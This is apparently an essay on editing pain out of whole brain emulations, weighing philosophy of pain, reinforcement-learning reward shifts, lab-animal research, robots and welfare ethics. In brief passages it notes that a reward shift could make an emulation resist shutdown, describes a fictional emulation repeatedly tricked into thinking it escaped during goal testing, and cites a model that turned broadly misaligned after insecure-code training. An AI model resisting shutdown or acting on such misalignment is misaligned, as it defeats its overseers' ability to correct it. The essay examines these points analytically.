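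Daniel Dennett's 1978 paper "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain" argues that our everyday idea of pain is inconsistent, so nothing could fit all of it. Dennett did not think that computers lack some special ingredient, so the paper is less reassuring about emulations than its title suggests. In a passage that Gwern quotes, people who get morphine before an injury say they feel no pain, while people who get it afterwards may say the pain is as intense as ever but they no longer mind. Anyone who believes both that pain is awful by nature and that people cannot be wrong about being in pain will struggle to accept the second report.

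Dennett expected a good theory of the brain to replace the everyday idea of pain, and he allowed that a robot built to fit that theory might feel pain. On his view, there may be no answer yet to whether W is pain. We can still ask whether the cook minds W, which matters more for her welfare. Pain asymbolia is the obvious human example of not minding pain, but many patients with the condition were also indifferent to danger.

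Philosophers who explain pain by its content give the engineer more specific advice. Klein thinks pain is a command. On his view, a W that is a command to let go, and that the cook cannot disregard, seems very much like a pain, though she might not suffer if she has no negative feelings about the command. Bain (2013), in *What makes pains unpleasant?*, objects that a command does not explain why an unpleasant pain gives someone a reason to act. He thinks the pain gives a reason because it presents something as bad.

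If Bain is right, the engineer could try to make W a bare command. The cook would let go without anything seeming bad to her. She might find this unsettling, as if her hand had moved by itself, and she would have to work out why she let go from what she knows about stoves. Or W could cause her to believe that the burn is bad for her hand. This belief need not be unpleasant, but Brand's patients presumably believed the same about their own hands and still injured them.

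*Painful Reasons* raises a different difficulty for functionalism. How pain feels explains what people do, as when someone drops a pan because it hurts. If hurting is only a tendency to do things like drop pans, this explanation is nearly empty, like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has the power to do so. Lewis has an answer, because he identified pain with the state that causes such behavior, not with the tendency itself. But if the feeling is separate from its effects in this way, something else might produce the same effects. The objection therefore weakens the case that W must hurt, but it doesn't show that W would be harmless.

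### Gradients of bliss

David Pearce proposes keeping the signals but raising the whole range of feeling, so that people and animals would live on "gradients of bliss", always feeling well but better at some times than others. A cook who burned her hand would become less happy, and she would pull it away to feel better again.

In reinforcement learning this is a baseline shift, which adds the same amount *c* to every outcome. An agent in an endless task values a course of action by adding up its future rewards, each discounted by how far off it is:

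*V* = *r*₀ + *gr*₁ + *g*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. The shift adds

*c* + *gc* + *g*²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − *g*)

With *c* = 10 and *g* = 0.9, every value rises by 100. The best option is still ahead by the same margin, so the agent makes the same choices.

The result changes if the agent can affect when the task ends. With *n* steps left, the shift adds *c*(1 − *gⁿ*)/(1 − *g*), which is larger for options that last longer. Suppose an emulated worker loses 1 unit of reward for each minute she spends in a smoky room, and the task ends when she leaves. Ignoring discounting, she loses 1 if she leaves after one minute and 10 if she leaves after ten, so she leaves at once. If an editor adds 10 to the reward for every minute in the room, she gains 9 by leaving after one minute and 90 by leaving after ten, so she stays.

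The editor can fix this by continuing to add 10 per minute after she leaves. Over ten minutes, leaving early is then worth 99 and staying is worth 90, so the gap is still 9. This fix does not work for death, because no reward arrives afterwards. Consider an emulation whose ordinary outcomes are all worth 0, and a shortcut that gains 0.5 but carries a 1% risk of death. Before the shift, the emulation has nothing to lose and takes the shortcut. After the shift, with *g* = 0.9, the future it could lose is worth 90, and 1% of that is 0.9, so it refuses. The edit has made it more careful to stay alive, and might also make it object to being switched off when it previously would not have cared.

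If a baseline shift leaves an agent's choices unchanged, that is good for safety but makes it harder to claim that the agent's welfare has improved. Brian Tomasik, in a 2014 paper that Gwern quotes, considers an agent with a fixed lifespan, whose decisions a baseline shift does not change. He finds it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering should depend on whether the program's numbers are negative. The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert points out that a robot whose behaviour has not changed would still yell for help when injured, so it seems that the shift has not removed its pain.

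Schubert also explains why an editor can't simply reward safety instead of punishing injury. If an agent gets +5 for returning to safety and loses nothing by leaving, it can keep earning 5 by walking into danger and back. Taking away 5 each time it leaves would prevent this, but would also reintroduce punishment.

An emulation could also behave the same way if its whole life were bad. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* suggests that some drugs may work by making everything except taking the drug feel bad, and that depressed people may live on gradients of discomfort. An observer who saw only an emulation's choices could not tell such a life from one spent on Pearce's gradients of bliss. The page suggests that people with a naturally high level of happiness already come close to living on gradients of bliss, except when they are in really severe pain. These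 people are the best evidence that Pearce's idea could work in a brain, but severe pain is what most needs replacing.

In the lever example, the shift makes every outcome positive but leaves the prediction errors unchanged. Before the shift, walking away was worth 0 and pressing was worth −8. With *c* = 10, they are worth 10 and 2. An agent that expects 10 from the lever and receives 2 still has a prediction error of −8. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate falls from 10 to 6, then 4, then 3. Each estimate is 10 higher than it would have been without the shift, and each error is the same size.

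This holds for the endless task too. There the prediction error is *r* + *gV*(next) − *V*(now), and after the shift it becomes

(*r* + *c*) + *g*[*V*(next) + *c*/(1 − *g*)] − [*V*(now) + *c*/(1 − *g*)]

The added terms cancel, because *c* + *gc*/(1 − *g*) equals *c*/(1 − *g*). If the error is what hurts, the agent suffers just as much as before.

The editor has to raise the agent's starting expectations along with its outcomes. If a newborn agent still expects 0 from everything, its first press turns out 2 better than expected. Walking away still looks worth 0, so the agent keeps pressing and burning its hand, just as it would if the editor had deleted the burn signal.

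Whether the shift helps therefore depends on which quantity makes a state feel bad. Edelman reviews theories that tie good and bad feelings to how quickly an agent's prediction errors are shrinking or growing. On these theories, a baseline shift that doesn't change any prediction errors shouldn't change the feelings either. They may explain disappointment, but they fit physical pain poorly. If only prediction error mattered, pain would fade as soon as it became predictable, but getting up still hurts people with chronic back pain who know that it will.

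So Pearce may still be right that the overall level matters, at least for pain. The editor would then have to find out what sets that level in a brain, since neurons don't store negative numbers. The editor could stop burns from activating the cells that respond to bad events, and have burns instead reduce the activity of cells that respond to good ones. But if a neuron normally fires five times a second, its rate can fall by only five, so a mild burn and a terrible one might both silence it. To leave room for a larger drop after a worse burn, the editor would have to raise the neuron's normal rate and prevent the brain from getting used to the new rate.

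### Changing who the pain belongs to

*Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (Agarwal and Edelman, 2020) proposes a different approach, which leaves bad feelings in place. The paper covers conscious AI in general, but a human emulation would suit the plan unusually well.

Agarwal and Edelman start from Metzinger's account of suffering. On this account, a system suffers only if it has a conscious self-model, feels something bad, and does not recognise the model as a model, so that it cannot escape the feeling. They reject three ways of preventing suffering. A system without a self-model could not relate its experiences to its own situation, and one without bad feelings would not prefer success to failure. A system that constantly perceived its experiences as representations would have to deal with a lot of useless detail about how it produced them.

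Instead, they suggest making the system identify with bare awareness, which Metzinger calls "minimal phenomenal experience", rather than with its self-model. Advanced meditators report something like this, a wakeful state with no particular content and no sense of being someone. Metzinger suggests that it depends on the ascending reticular activating system, a brainstem network that keeps the brain awake. A builder would make this network's signal easier for the machine to notice, then train the machine in meditation and perhaps give it relevant philosophy to read. The self-model and the aversion to harm would keep running in the background.

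An emulation of a person would already have a copy of that brainstem network, and an emulation of an experienced meditator would also have the training. Some meditators say that pain bothers them less. But under this plan the emulation would still have bad feelings, and would just not regard them as belonging to anyone. If pain is bad however its owner thinks of it, this would do little to make the pain less bad.

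Edelman later turned against the idea. In his 2022 chapter, he points out that breathing is a bad example of a process that can run impersonally, because nobody stays detached while suffocating. He also argues that a self-model helps an agent learn by letting it assign credit and blame to itself, and that an agent that regards its mistakes as "nobody's fault" is unlikely to learn much from them. He thinks giving up the self may work in a monastery but not in a crisis. He now thinks separating consciousness from suffering is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, without drastically changing how consciousness feels and how well it works. He supports Metzinger's call for a moratorium on developing conscious AI.

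The point about suffocation is good, but it shows only that most people can't detach themselves from such a feeling, and Agarwal and Edelman proposed building a system that could. The point about blame is weaker, because the simple learner that traced a burn back from the stove to the kitchen had no self-model. It had to record which step came before the burn, but it didn't have to feel that the step was its own. A person may learn differently, because guilt and pride affect what she remembers and practises. Even so, an emulation might be able to record that its own left hand touched the stove without feeling that the pain was happening to it, though nobody has shown that a human brain can do this.

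Agarwal and Edelman's other proposal draws on reinforcement learning. Many learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses what to do and a critic that scores the results. If the system's self-model includes only the actor, a bad score arrives from outside and the system can do nothing about it. They propose extending the self-model to include the critic, so that the system understands where the bad feeling comes from and can see that it will end as performance improves. They concede that this would not help a system whose goals are unattainable.

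A cook who burns her hand may know that her brain produces the pain and that it will fade by the weekend. Knowing this may keep her from panicking, but her hand still hurts. Identifying with a critic might even make things worse, as it does for people who judge themselves harshly.

They also mention a more radical version, in which the system switches off its self-model during routine work. Monitoring programs would restore it for hard decisions, to learn new skills and in emergencies. On Metzinger's view, the system could not suffer while the self-model was off. This could spare an emulated cook the ache of standing all day, if her body shifted its weight automatically, as the runner's did. But a hand on a hot stove is an emergency, so the monitoring programs would restore her self-model just as the burn began to hurt.

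## What the edit costs in a laboratory animal, a worker and a robot

The drawbacks of removing pain from an emulation depend on what the emulation is for and whether its body can suffer lasting damage. Researchers who use an emulated mouse need it to react as a real mouse would, including when it is hurt. An emulated cook who burns her hand has little to learn from the pain if the program gives her a new hand the next morning. If the hand belongs to a robot, however, the burn may ruin it.

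### A mouse for testing drugs

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that researchers could run some experiments on accurate emulations before trying them on living animals. Leaving out an emulated mouse's pain signals, as Sandberg proposed, could spare it a lot of suffering. But because normal mice feel pain, the emulation's response to a drug may not predict a real animal's.

Researchers already have this argument about painkillers. *Pain and Laboratory Animals* (Carbone and Austin, 2016) describes how scientists sometimes leave pain untreated after surgery because they fear that the drugs will distort their data. But untreated pain also distorts data, since it affects an animal's immune system, appetite and social behaviour. When researchers inject rats with tumour cells, for example, the number of tumours that grow in the lungs depends on whether the rats have had surgery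 and which painkiller, if any, they received. Pain from surgery weakens the immune system and lets more tumours grow. Some painkillers also weaken it, while others counteract the effect of the pain, so neither treated nor untreated rats provide an undistorted baseline.

Carbone and Austin reviewed 400 articles on experiments involving major surgery. They found no mention of postoperative painkillers in 302 of them, and none of the 302 stated that the researchers had withheld painkillers. Reporting has improved only slowly since then. *Refinement of the motorised laminectomy-assisted rat spinal cord injury model* cites a review of skull surgery in rats and mice, in which 87.8% of reports from 2009 and 74.8% of those from 2019 omitted pain relief and anaesthesia. Anyone building an emulated mouse therefore has to check it against published results, often without knowing whether the real mice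 were in pain.

The ARRIVE guidelines' *Recommended set*, which covers what scientists should report about animal experiments, now states that both pain and its treatment add variability. It recommends that researchers justify any decision to withhold painkillers. *The IMPROVE Guidelines*, for research on strokes, recommend painkillers for every animal, so that the treated and control groups do not differ in pain relief. They add that doctors would treat a stroke patient's pain, so leaving an animal in pain does not make it a better model of the patient. By the same reasoning, a pain-free emulated mouse might predict a patient on painkillers better than an untreated real mouse does.

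Input removal also avoids the side effects of drugs. Buprenorphine, a common opioid for laboratory animals, can change how much brain damage a stroke causes. *Increased incidence of weight-loss-associated humane endpoints in rats administered buprenorphine* links a slow-release version to more rats losing enough weight after a brain injury to reach the limit for ending the experiment.

Whether a pain-free mouse gives the right answer depends on how pain and the drug under test combine. Suppose that the result of a test is

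*y* = *b* + *pP* + *dD* + *iPD*

where *P* is 1 if the mouse is in pain and 0 if not, and *D* is 1 if it gets the drug and 0 if not. Here *b* is the result with neither, *p* is the effect of pain, *d* is the effect of the drug, and *i* is the amount by which pain changes the drug's effect. Comparing treated with untreated mice gives *d* if the mice are pain-free and *d* + *i* if they are in pain. The term *p* cancels, because both groups have it. So pain can change the result a great deal without spoiling the test, as long as it does not change what the drug does.

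Suppose a mouse takes 40 seconds to find food in a maze, or 55 if it is in pain, and a memory drug saves 10 seconds either way. A pain-free emulation would show the same 10-second benefit. Now suppose a painkiller cuts the time for a mouse in pain from 55 seconds to 43. It would save no time in the emulation, so a researcher would reject an effective painkiller.

Finding out whether *i* is zero is hard. *Testing perioperative meloxicam analgesia to enhance welfare while preserving model validity* reports that giving mice a painkiller around the time of brain injections did not harm the key results of a seizure experiment. But the drug did not measurably improve the animals' welfare in the following days, so it may have removed little pain, and the result doesn't establish that the experiment would still work after the edit.

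Mice given painkillers may often still be in pain after surgery. *Analgesic drug efficacy in mouse postoperative pain* (Schran, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) combined 43 studies of painkillers given to mice around surgery. The drugs made mice much less sensitive to touch and heat, by 1.12 standard deviations on average. On spontaneous signs of pain, such as facial expressions and guarding the wound, the average improvement was only 0.12, which could be chance. Many of the studies had a high risk of bias, and facial expressions may be a poor measure. Even so, if an experiment gives the same result with and without a painkiller, both groups of mice may have been in pain. An emulated mouse with no damage signals would be in a state few real mice have been in after surgery.

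A mouse emulation that cannot feel pain could not be used for pain research. It also could not be used in memory tests that teach a mouse which box to avoid by giving it electric shocks, though a memory drug could be tested in a maze with food instead. Safety tests would fail to detect that a drug causes pain, as some cancer drugs do by damaging nerves. A drug with one good effect and one painful one would look better than it is. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint on suffering in emulations, cites as evidence the "Doogie" mice of 1999, which had extra copies of part of a receptor and learned unusually well. Later experiments found that these mice also reacted more strongly to lasting pain. A pain-free emulation of the same change would have shown only the improved learning.

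Other experiments cannot be done on a brain emulation, with or without the edit. *Disruption of yqhG attenuates virulence in methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus* describes an infection experiment in which researchers gave the mice no painkillers because some of these drugs affect immune responses. A brain emulation with a simple virtual body has no immune system that the drugs or the pain could affect.

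Researchers could keep the pain pathway in the emulation and switch it on only for experiments that need it, but then pain research would hurt the emulated mouse just as it hurts a real one. Researchers could avoid this for some drugs. A local anaesthetic, for example, stops damage signals before they reach the brain, so it could be tested on an emulated nerve and spinal cord without a brain. If Devor is right that pain may arise in the brainstem, the model would have to leave out the brainstem as well.

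### An office worker whose injuries can be undone

Suppose the emulation of an accountant scalds her hand with virtual coffee at work. The program can replace the damaged hand with a saved copy and leave her brain alone, so she keeps her memories. Restoring the whole emulation from a backup would erase some of them and waste her employer's money. A forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that running a human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so losing an eight-hour day would cost $160,000 to $640,000. Nobody would hire an emulated accountant at that price, but repairing only the hand would still make sense if computing became a thousand times cheaper.

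Replacing the hand doesn't undo the pain she already felt. In a body like this, pain makes her suffer and protects almost nothing, so there is a strong case for removing it. The developers could go further and make coffee unable to scald. The only pain left to edit would then be pain that starts in her brain, such as an old backache that came with the scan. They could do all of this without taking away her body. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* argues that a virtual body could in principle provide a sense of agency and of the boundary between oneself and others, neither of which obviously requires pain.

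Restoring her from a backup does not recover money that a client loses through her mistakes at work. Suppose that sending a client's accounts without checking them saves her time worth +1, but one set in ten contains a serious error. When she finds out about an error, she feels regret worth −20. On average, not checking is worth 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1, so she learns to check. If an editor deletes the regret, not checking is worth +1, so she learns to skip the check.

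People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex give some idea of what losing regret does. In 2004 Nathalie Camille and her colleagues had healthy people and patients with this damage choose between two gambles, then showed them what the other gamble would have paid. Healthy people felt regret when the other gamble would have paid more, and they began to choose in ways that avoided it. The patients reported no regret and did not learn to avoid it. The damage may have affected more than regret, but the experiment fits the idea that regret changes people's later choices.

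Worry also helps the accountant avoid mistakes, for example by making her reread an email before she sends it. Social hurt helps her notice them afterwards, as when a colleague stops speaking to her and she realises that the email was rude. She might manage with less of both, and a conscientious person can check accounts without feeling bad about anything. But an editor who removed all three would be relying on her conscientiousness alone, and other people would bear the consequences if it failed.

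Input removal leaves these feelings in place because none of them starts with a damage signal from the body. Deletion inside the brain is riskier because it might remove some of them along with pain. In a 2003 experiment, people had more activity in the anterior cingulate, a region also active during physical pain, when other players left them out of a computer ball game. Later scans suggested that rejection and physical pain produce different patterns of activity there, so the overlap may be smaller. Still, there is no reason to take the risk with an accountant, since input removal, the simplest edit, already stops the pain she can best do without.

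### A robot that can break

If the accountant takes a job controlling a robot that repairs power lines, restoring her brain from a backup won't fix a burned-out motor. The robot has no nociceptors, so its engineers have to choose which of its sensors, if any, to connect to her pain pathway. They can leave pain out without editing her brain by connecting none of them.

They should not rely on her pain for fast reactions in any case. If her emulation runs at a tenth of normal speed, a reaction that takes a person half a second takes her five seconds, and by then the arm may be destroyed. The robot's controller has to pull the arm back and limit how hard it can push. A steel arm can break someone's wrist without being damaged, so a pain signal for the arm would not protect people nearby.

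Bomb-disposal technicians already drive robots by camera and feel no pain when the robot is damaged. They manage with training, warning displays and regular maintenance. This suggests that an emulation might also manage a robot without pain, but a technician drives for only an hour or two, with her full attention on the robot. An emulation that lived in a robot would have to look after it all day, even while thinking about something else.

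Small, repeated damage is therefore the larger risk. A robot can measure each motor's temperature and count each joint's movements, whereas a person with a worn hip has no such record. The emulation still has to act on the readings, and Brand's patients often failed to act on their warning lights. In Maass's simulations, the prospect of losing income was enough to make agents heed a damage signal that carried no penalty of its own. An emulation that cared about its work, or paid for its own repairs, might have enough reason to stop in time.

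How much the remaining mistakes matter depends on whether broken parts can be replaced. Suppose the emulation breaks two more grippers a year without pain than with it, and each gripper costs $3,000. Spending $6,000 to avoid a year of pain seems well worth it. But Ars Technica also reports the view that emulations would be ideal for exploring space, and a robot on Mars may have no spare gripper. Engineers would then have more reason to keep some pain, though they could first try a stronger guard and slower, more careful movements.

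If the engineers do connect the sensors to her pain pathway, they need to plan for sensor failures. Edelman argues that suffering may follow when a system cannot act on its aversion to its own state. A heat sensor stuck at its highest reading would put the emulation in that position, because moving the arm away would not stop the signal. The engineers could let her switch off the signal from any joint, but only after she has locked that joint. That would end the pain without letting her ignore the warning and carry on, as some of Brand's patients did.

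### A faulty early copy

The first emulations will probably have faults, and their makers may be tempted to remove pain as a precaution. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial successes are likely to come first, because getting some of a brain's abilities into a computer is much easier than getting all of them. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after.

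Giuseppe Comerci's article on pain and virtual brains appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics*, according to the University of Bonn's *If the code hurts* (2026). He has also written about medical "digital twins" of the brain. His paper *Can digital brain twins dissolve the uncertainties surrounding unresponsive wakefulness?* discusses the objection that the word "twin" overstates the likeness, since these models only approximate the brain. This matters for pain because an approximate model may have distress that the original brain never had.

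In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) distinguish two sources of mental disorder in an emulation, neither of which has to involve the pain pathway. They mainly argue that a copy of every function of a human brain must include its tendency to become mentally ill. On that view, even a perfect copy of a healthy person could later become depressed. They also mention, but don't pursue, mistakes in building the emulation as a second source.

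An emulation built without lungs still has carbon dioxide sensors in its brainstem, and the program has to give them some value. If a programmer sets that value too high, the emulation may feel that it is suffocating, and breathing won't relieve it. Removing the emulation's damage signals would not stop this feeling. The programmer has to correct the carbon dioxide value, an input unrelated to injury.

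A fault can also come from the arithmetic. A computer cannot follow a neuron's voltage continuously, so it jumps from one moment to the next. Linssen and Koene explain that halving the size of the jump typically doubles the amount of computation, which gives developers a reason to make the jumps large. For the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest method is

*v* ← *v* + (Δ*t*/τ)(*I* − *v*)

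where Δ*t* is the size of the jump and *I* now stands for all the neuron's input. Suppose that τ is 10 milliseconds, *I* is a steady 10 millivolts and the neuron fires at 12. A real neuron of this kind would rise towards 10 and never fire. With jumps of 1 millisecond, the simulated one does the same. With jumps of 15 milliseconds, its voltage goes from 0 to 15 in a single step, and it fires.

Few modellers would use jumps that large, but smaller errors in billions of neurons could still add up. If they made the whole network overactive, the result might resemble a seizure or terror, or be unlike anything a person has felt. An editor who cut the pain pathway in response to this distress would be treating the wrong part of the brain, when a shorter time step might fix the problem.

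Comparing the edited emulation with an unedited twin would not reveal the mistake, because both copies have the same fault. Developers need to compare the emulation with recordings made from the original brain before the scan. They should also check for distress in general, because a monitor that covers only the pain pathway could miss panic.

A test copy that runs for a few minutes loses little if its pain is removed, since it has no body to protect and no future work to do. But the edit may achieve very little, and it might hide a symptom that would have helped the developers find the fault. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection as an ethical issue. If developers try 50 versions of a brain and keep the best, they reject 49, and some of those may have been in distress for as long as they ran.

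Developers could reduce that number by testing the visual system, the spinal cord and other parts separately before connecting them into a brain that might feel something. They could first run the whole brain for a fraction of a second at a time, checking its activity after each run. They could also begin with a simulated general anaesthetic and lift it only once the activity matched that of the original brain under the same drug. Developers could use anaesthesia without knowing which pathway was causing the distress, though a badly built brain might not respond to it normally.

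## Whether the edit is good for the emulation, and who may decide

A woman who ran marathons before her scan might still run them as an emulation, in a virtual body. If an editor removed the unpleasantness of her pain but left the sensation, a blister would still burn but no longer bother her. If the edit worked and took nothing else away, which nobody has clearly achieved in a living person, whether she was better off would depend on what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that.

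### Three accounts of welfare

Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life better or worse. On their view the edit removes something bad, and any drawback lies in what happens later. Say that a day is worth +10 to the runner before counting pain, that ordinary aches take off 1, and that a lasting injury would cut the 10 to 5. If the edit leads her to spend a fraction *f* of her days with injuries she would otherwise have avoided, her average day is worth

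10 − 5*f*

instead of 9. She gains as long as *f* is below a fifth. If chronic pain takes off 6 instead of 1, her days are worth only 4 before the edit, and she gains even if she has such an injury every day afterwards. In a virtual body that the program repairs overnight, *f* is close to zero.

Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Pain is bad for the runner because she wants it to stop. The edit removes that want, which is better than leaving it frustrated. But she also wants to keep her knees, and the edit may make that harder. She may also want to finish a race despite the pain, in which case the edit takes away something she cared about. A desire theorist can't judge the edit without knowing what the runner wants, and could judge it differently for two runners with the same aches.

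Other philosophers think that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists usually include knowledge, achievement and relationships, and often pleasure. The runner loses little knowledge, since she still feels where she is hurt. Bradley and Saad allow that suffering can enhance a runner's achievement in a race, so her next marathon may be less of an achievement. But she still has to train, pace herself and cope with being out of breath, and most achievements, such as learning a language, have little to do with physical pain. Her relationships could suffer if the edit affected more than physical pain, for example by dulling her response to a crying child.

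On all three accounts, it is good to remove the unpleasantness of a backache that has outlasted its injury. The ache feels bad, she wants it gone, and it keeps her from her work and her friends.

The accounts diverge when the edit also changes what she values. Suppose it makes her as indifferent to her body as Anna H. was, and the program repairs every injury. A hedonist would not object. A desire theorist has to decide whether to count the wants she had before the edit, when the idea would have appalled her, or the wants she has now. An objective-list theorist who counts caring for oneself as a good would say she has lost something whether or not she misses it.

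Bradley and Saad discuss a more extreme case from Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Sun Probe is a conscious scientific instrument whose makers gave it a deep wish to plunge into the sun and intense pleasure in doing so. A hedonist or a simple desire theorist has to say that its life goes well while it lasts. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that if the mission is trivial enough, Sun Probe lacks self-respect and its makers were wrong to build it. A company could similarly edit a worker to enjoy whatever it needed her to do. When the people making an edit also profit from it, the emulation's pleasure and satisfied desires are not a safe guide to whether the edit is good for it.

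The right account may also depend on the creature. *Painless Meat and Anthropomorphic Objections* (2009), a blog post, argues that bodily harm matters to people because they are reflective and have larger goals, whereas the welfare of "lower" animals is most plausibly just pleasure and pain. On that view, injuring an animal that feels no pain hardly matters. This overlooks harms that even a hedonist would count, since a lame animal misses the pleasure of running about, and an infected wound can make it feel feverish and sick without hurting. Still, if the view is roughly right, the edit is easier to justify for an emulated mouse than for the runner.

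### Livestock that would not mind pain

The blog post was a reply to the closest precedent for this edit, a proposal about farm animals by the philosopher Adam Shriver. Shriver (2009), in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, argued roughly as follows:

1. We should prevent unnecessary suffering when we can, and factory farms cause a great deal of it.
2. Too few people will give up meat to end that suffering.
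3. Animals engineered to lack the unpleasantness of pain would suffer less on the same farms.
4. People would accept such animals if the change cost them little.
5. So we ought to replace today's livestock with them.

For the second step he points out that the average American ate 190 pounds of meat in 1975 and 222 pounds in 2007. For the third he relies on two kinds of engineered mice. One kind lacked two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, that help strengthen connections in the anterior cingulate after an injury. These mice reacted normally to brief heat but licked a paw much less than normal mice after an injection of formalin. When researchers injected the cingulate with a drug that boosts the chemical these enzymes make, the licking returned. The other kind lacked a small protein, P311. These mice were normally sensitive to heat and pressure but did not learn to avoid the place where they had received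 formalin. This test, like the one on rats with cingulate damage, uses learning to measure unpleasantness, so the P311 mice might have suffered and failed to learn from it.

Shriver accepts that the engineered animals might be worse at learning what harms them. He thinks sows and veal calves could still do well, because they spend most of their lives in pens where they can hardly injure themselves. This is an uncomfortable recommendation, since it makes the edit safest for the animals in the worst conditions. Emulations don't face the same trade-off. An emulated accountant would be safe without confinement because the program can replace her hand if she injures it.

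Several critics complained that the proposal excuses the farms. According to The Rumpus' *Livestock Without Pain* (2009), Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* is Shriver's starting point, replied that removing the animals' pain would not be enough to make intensive farming acceptable, because cruelty is not the industry's only flaw. Faunalytics' *Pain-Free Animals* objects that the idea treats suffering as purely physical and ignores mental anguish. Shriver himself worried that handlers would become more careless or cruel. *Knock out meat continued* (2009) argues that he should worry more, because handlers who know that the animals feel less pain will hold back less, even if the animals still feel some.

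This objection applies fully to emulations. Suppose that an hour of abuse causes an emulated worker 10 units of suffering through pain and 4 through fear and humiliation. If her owner abuses her for two hours a day, she suffers 28 units. The edit removes the pain, leaving 4 units an hour, but if her owner then feels free to abuse her for eight hours a day, she suffers 32 units. With these numbers, the edit increases her suffering if it makes the abuse more than three and a half times as common.

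Shriver endorses the philosopher Bernard Rollin's rule that engineered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock would be without the engineering. To apply it to emulations, we should compare how well off a worker will be after the edit with how well off she would have been without it, taking into account how her owner would treat her in each case. An edit can make every hour of abuse less bad and still fail this test if it leads her owner to abuse her more. It is more likely to pass if it comes with better treatment. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg wanted researchers to ensure a high quality of life for their virtual subjects as well as relieve their suffering.

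An editor could try to remove fear and humiliation too. Shriver notes that the cingulate is involved in anxiety, depression and social pain, and he is less worried about later abuse if the edit also reduces these. He also cites studies in which mother mammals stopped responding to the cries of their young after losing the cingulate, in a discussion of dairy cows that are distressed when farmers take their calves away. Such a change may spare a cow distress, but an emulated mother who stopped responding to her child would have lost one of the most valuable things in her life.

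Some people think that farming violates animals' rights however little the animals suffer. Shriver replies that if the farms are going to continue anyway, the choice is between violating rights while causing suffering and just violating rights. This argument works fairly well for cattle, because the industry exists and most people eat its products. It works badly for emulations, because nobody runs a factory of emulated workers, and their makers can still decide to treat them well or not to create them. Shriver adds in a footnote that cultured meat would be better than engineered animals, because it would remove any uncertainty about suffering. The equivalent for office work would be a program that is not a copy of anyone and cannot feel.

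He also worries that once regulators have approved one engineered animal, companies may press for others that raise profits at the animals' expense. This worry is more serious for emulations than for cattle, because a company that can remove an emulated worker's pain has most of the tools it needs to remove her reluctance to work all night.

### Blind chickens

Some critics think that such edits diminish the animal. The best-known example, which the philosopher Paul Thompson discussed in a 2008 paper, is a strain of hens that are blind from birth. They seem to cope better with crowded sheds, where sighted hens peck at one another. If blindness spares a hen suffering, it is hard to object on welfare grounds, yet many people feel that breeding blind hens for the sheds would be wrong. Thompson thought this was a puzzle. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Anaesthe-steak™* reports that many people also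 find the idea of pain-free animals "disquieting or frankly disturbing".

Clare Palmer, another philosopher, replied in 2011 that the puzzle is even harder. A hen that is blind from birth never had sight to lose, and if the breeder had chosen otherwise, a different hen would have existed. So it is hard to identify any hen the breeder harmed. The runner, however, existed before her edit, so if it diminishes her, she has lost something.

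Losing the unpleasantness of pain is quite different from losing sight, though. A hen that goes blind loses a source of pleasure and information, while the runner still gets the information from a blister and loses only an unpleasantness she never enjoyed. Few people would call Jo Cameron diminished. The complaint is much stronger against an edit that also removes the runner's concern for her body.

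### Emma and the disabled pain centre

Emma, the fictional emulation in Bradley and Saad's paper, belongs to a company called OpenMind that wants her to be safe and useful. The company uses painful stimuli to discourage some of her behaviour. When she has a thought the company doesn't want, an automated process makes her stressed, anxious or afraid until she stops having it. OpenMind puts her through exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive, and repeatedly tricks her into believing that she has escaped. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her settings and tests her again.

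Bradley and Saad consider whether OpenMind could spare her some of this by disabling her pain centre from the start. They accept that doing so might make her less prone to suffering, but think it would probably harm her by impairing her ability to function.

They support this claim only briefly, with a reference to Sandberg's 2014 paper and two comparisons. They say it is hard to stop people from entering a particular mental state while leaving the rest of their psychology intact, and hard to change how a language model behaves in only one narrow area. For the second comparison, they cite experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Both comparisons suggest that narrow edits tend to have wider effects, but neither shows that losing pain is bad for someone.

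The Pakistani children who bit off parts of their tongues and Maass's simulated machines are better evidence. Both had to learn about danger without a damage signal. Emma is only partly like them, because the adults whose scans were averaged to make her already knew that stoves can burn them. Nobody knows how much of their caution she would keep.

A loss of function is bad for Emma if she injures herself or can't finish what she starts, but it may not be if she only becomes less useful to OpenMind. Even a real impairment has to be weighed against the suffering the edit prevents. One stage of her training lasts about 10 million subjective years, so if she spent 1% of it in pain, that would be 100,000 years. A hedonist could accept a lot of impairment to avoid that. A better reason to doubt that the edit would help her is that OpenMind could keep training her with fear.

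The claim does not extend easily to a later edit. An emulation copied from an adult has already learned most of what people learn from pain, though the injuries of people with asymbolia suggest that this is not enough if the edit removes too much. Partial edits are even further from the case Bradley and Saad had in mind. If an edit limits only the worst pain, milder pain still warns the emulation and bothers her, so the case that the edit impairs her is weak.

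### Asking the person

The runner could give permission before her scan. She might let an editor limit severe pain but require the editor to leave grief alone and to undo the edit if the emulation asks. If the emulation is the same person as the original, her permission resembles the instructions patients leave for doctors in case they can't speak for themselves. If the emulation is a new person who remembers signing, the permission is more like a decision parents make for a child, which has to serve the child's interests. In both cases the emulation should be able to overrule it, because the original was guessing about life in a body she had never had and, if the scan destroyed her brain, only the emulation can revise the permission.

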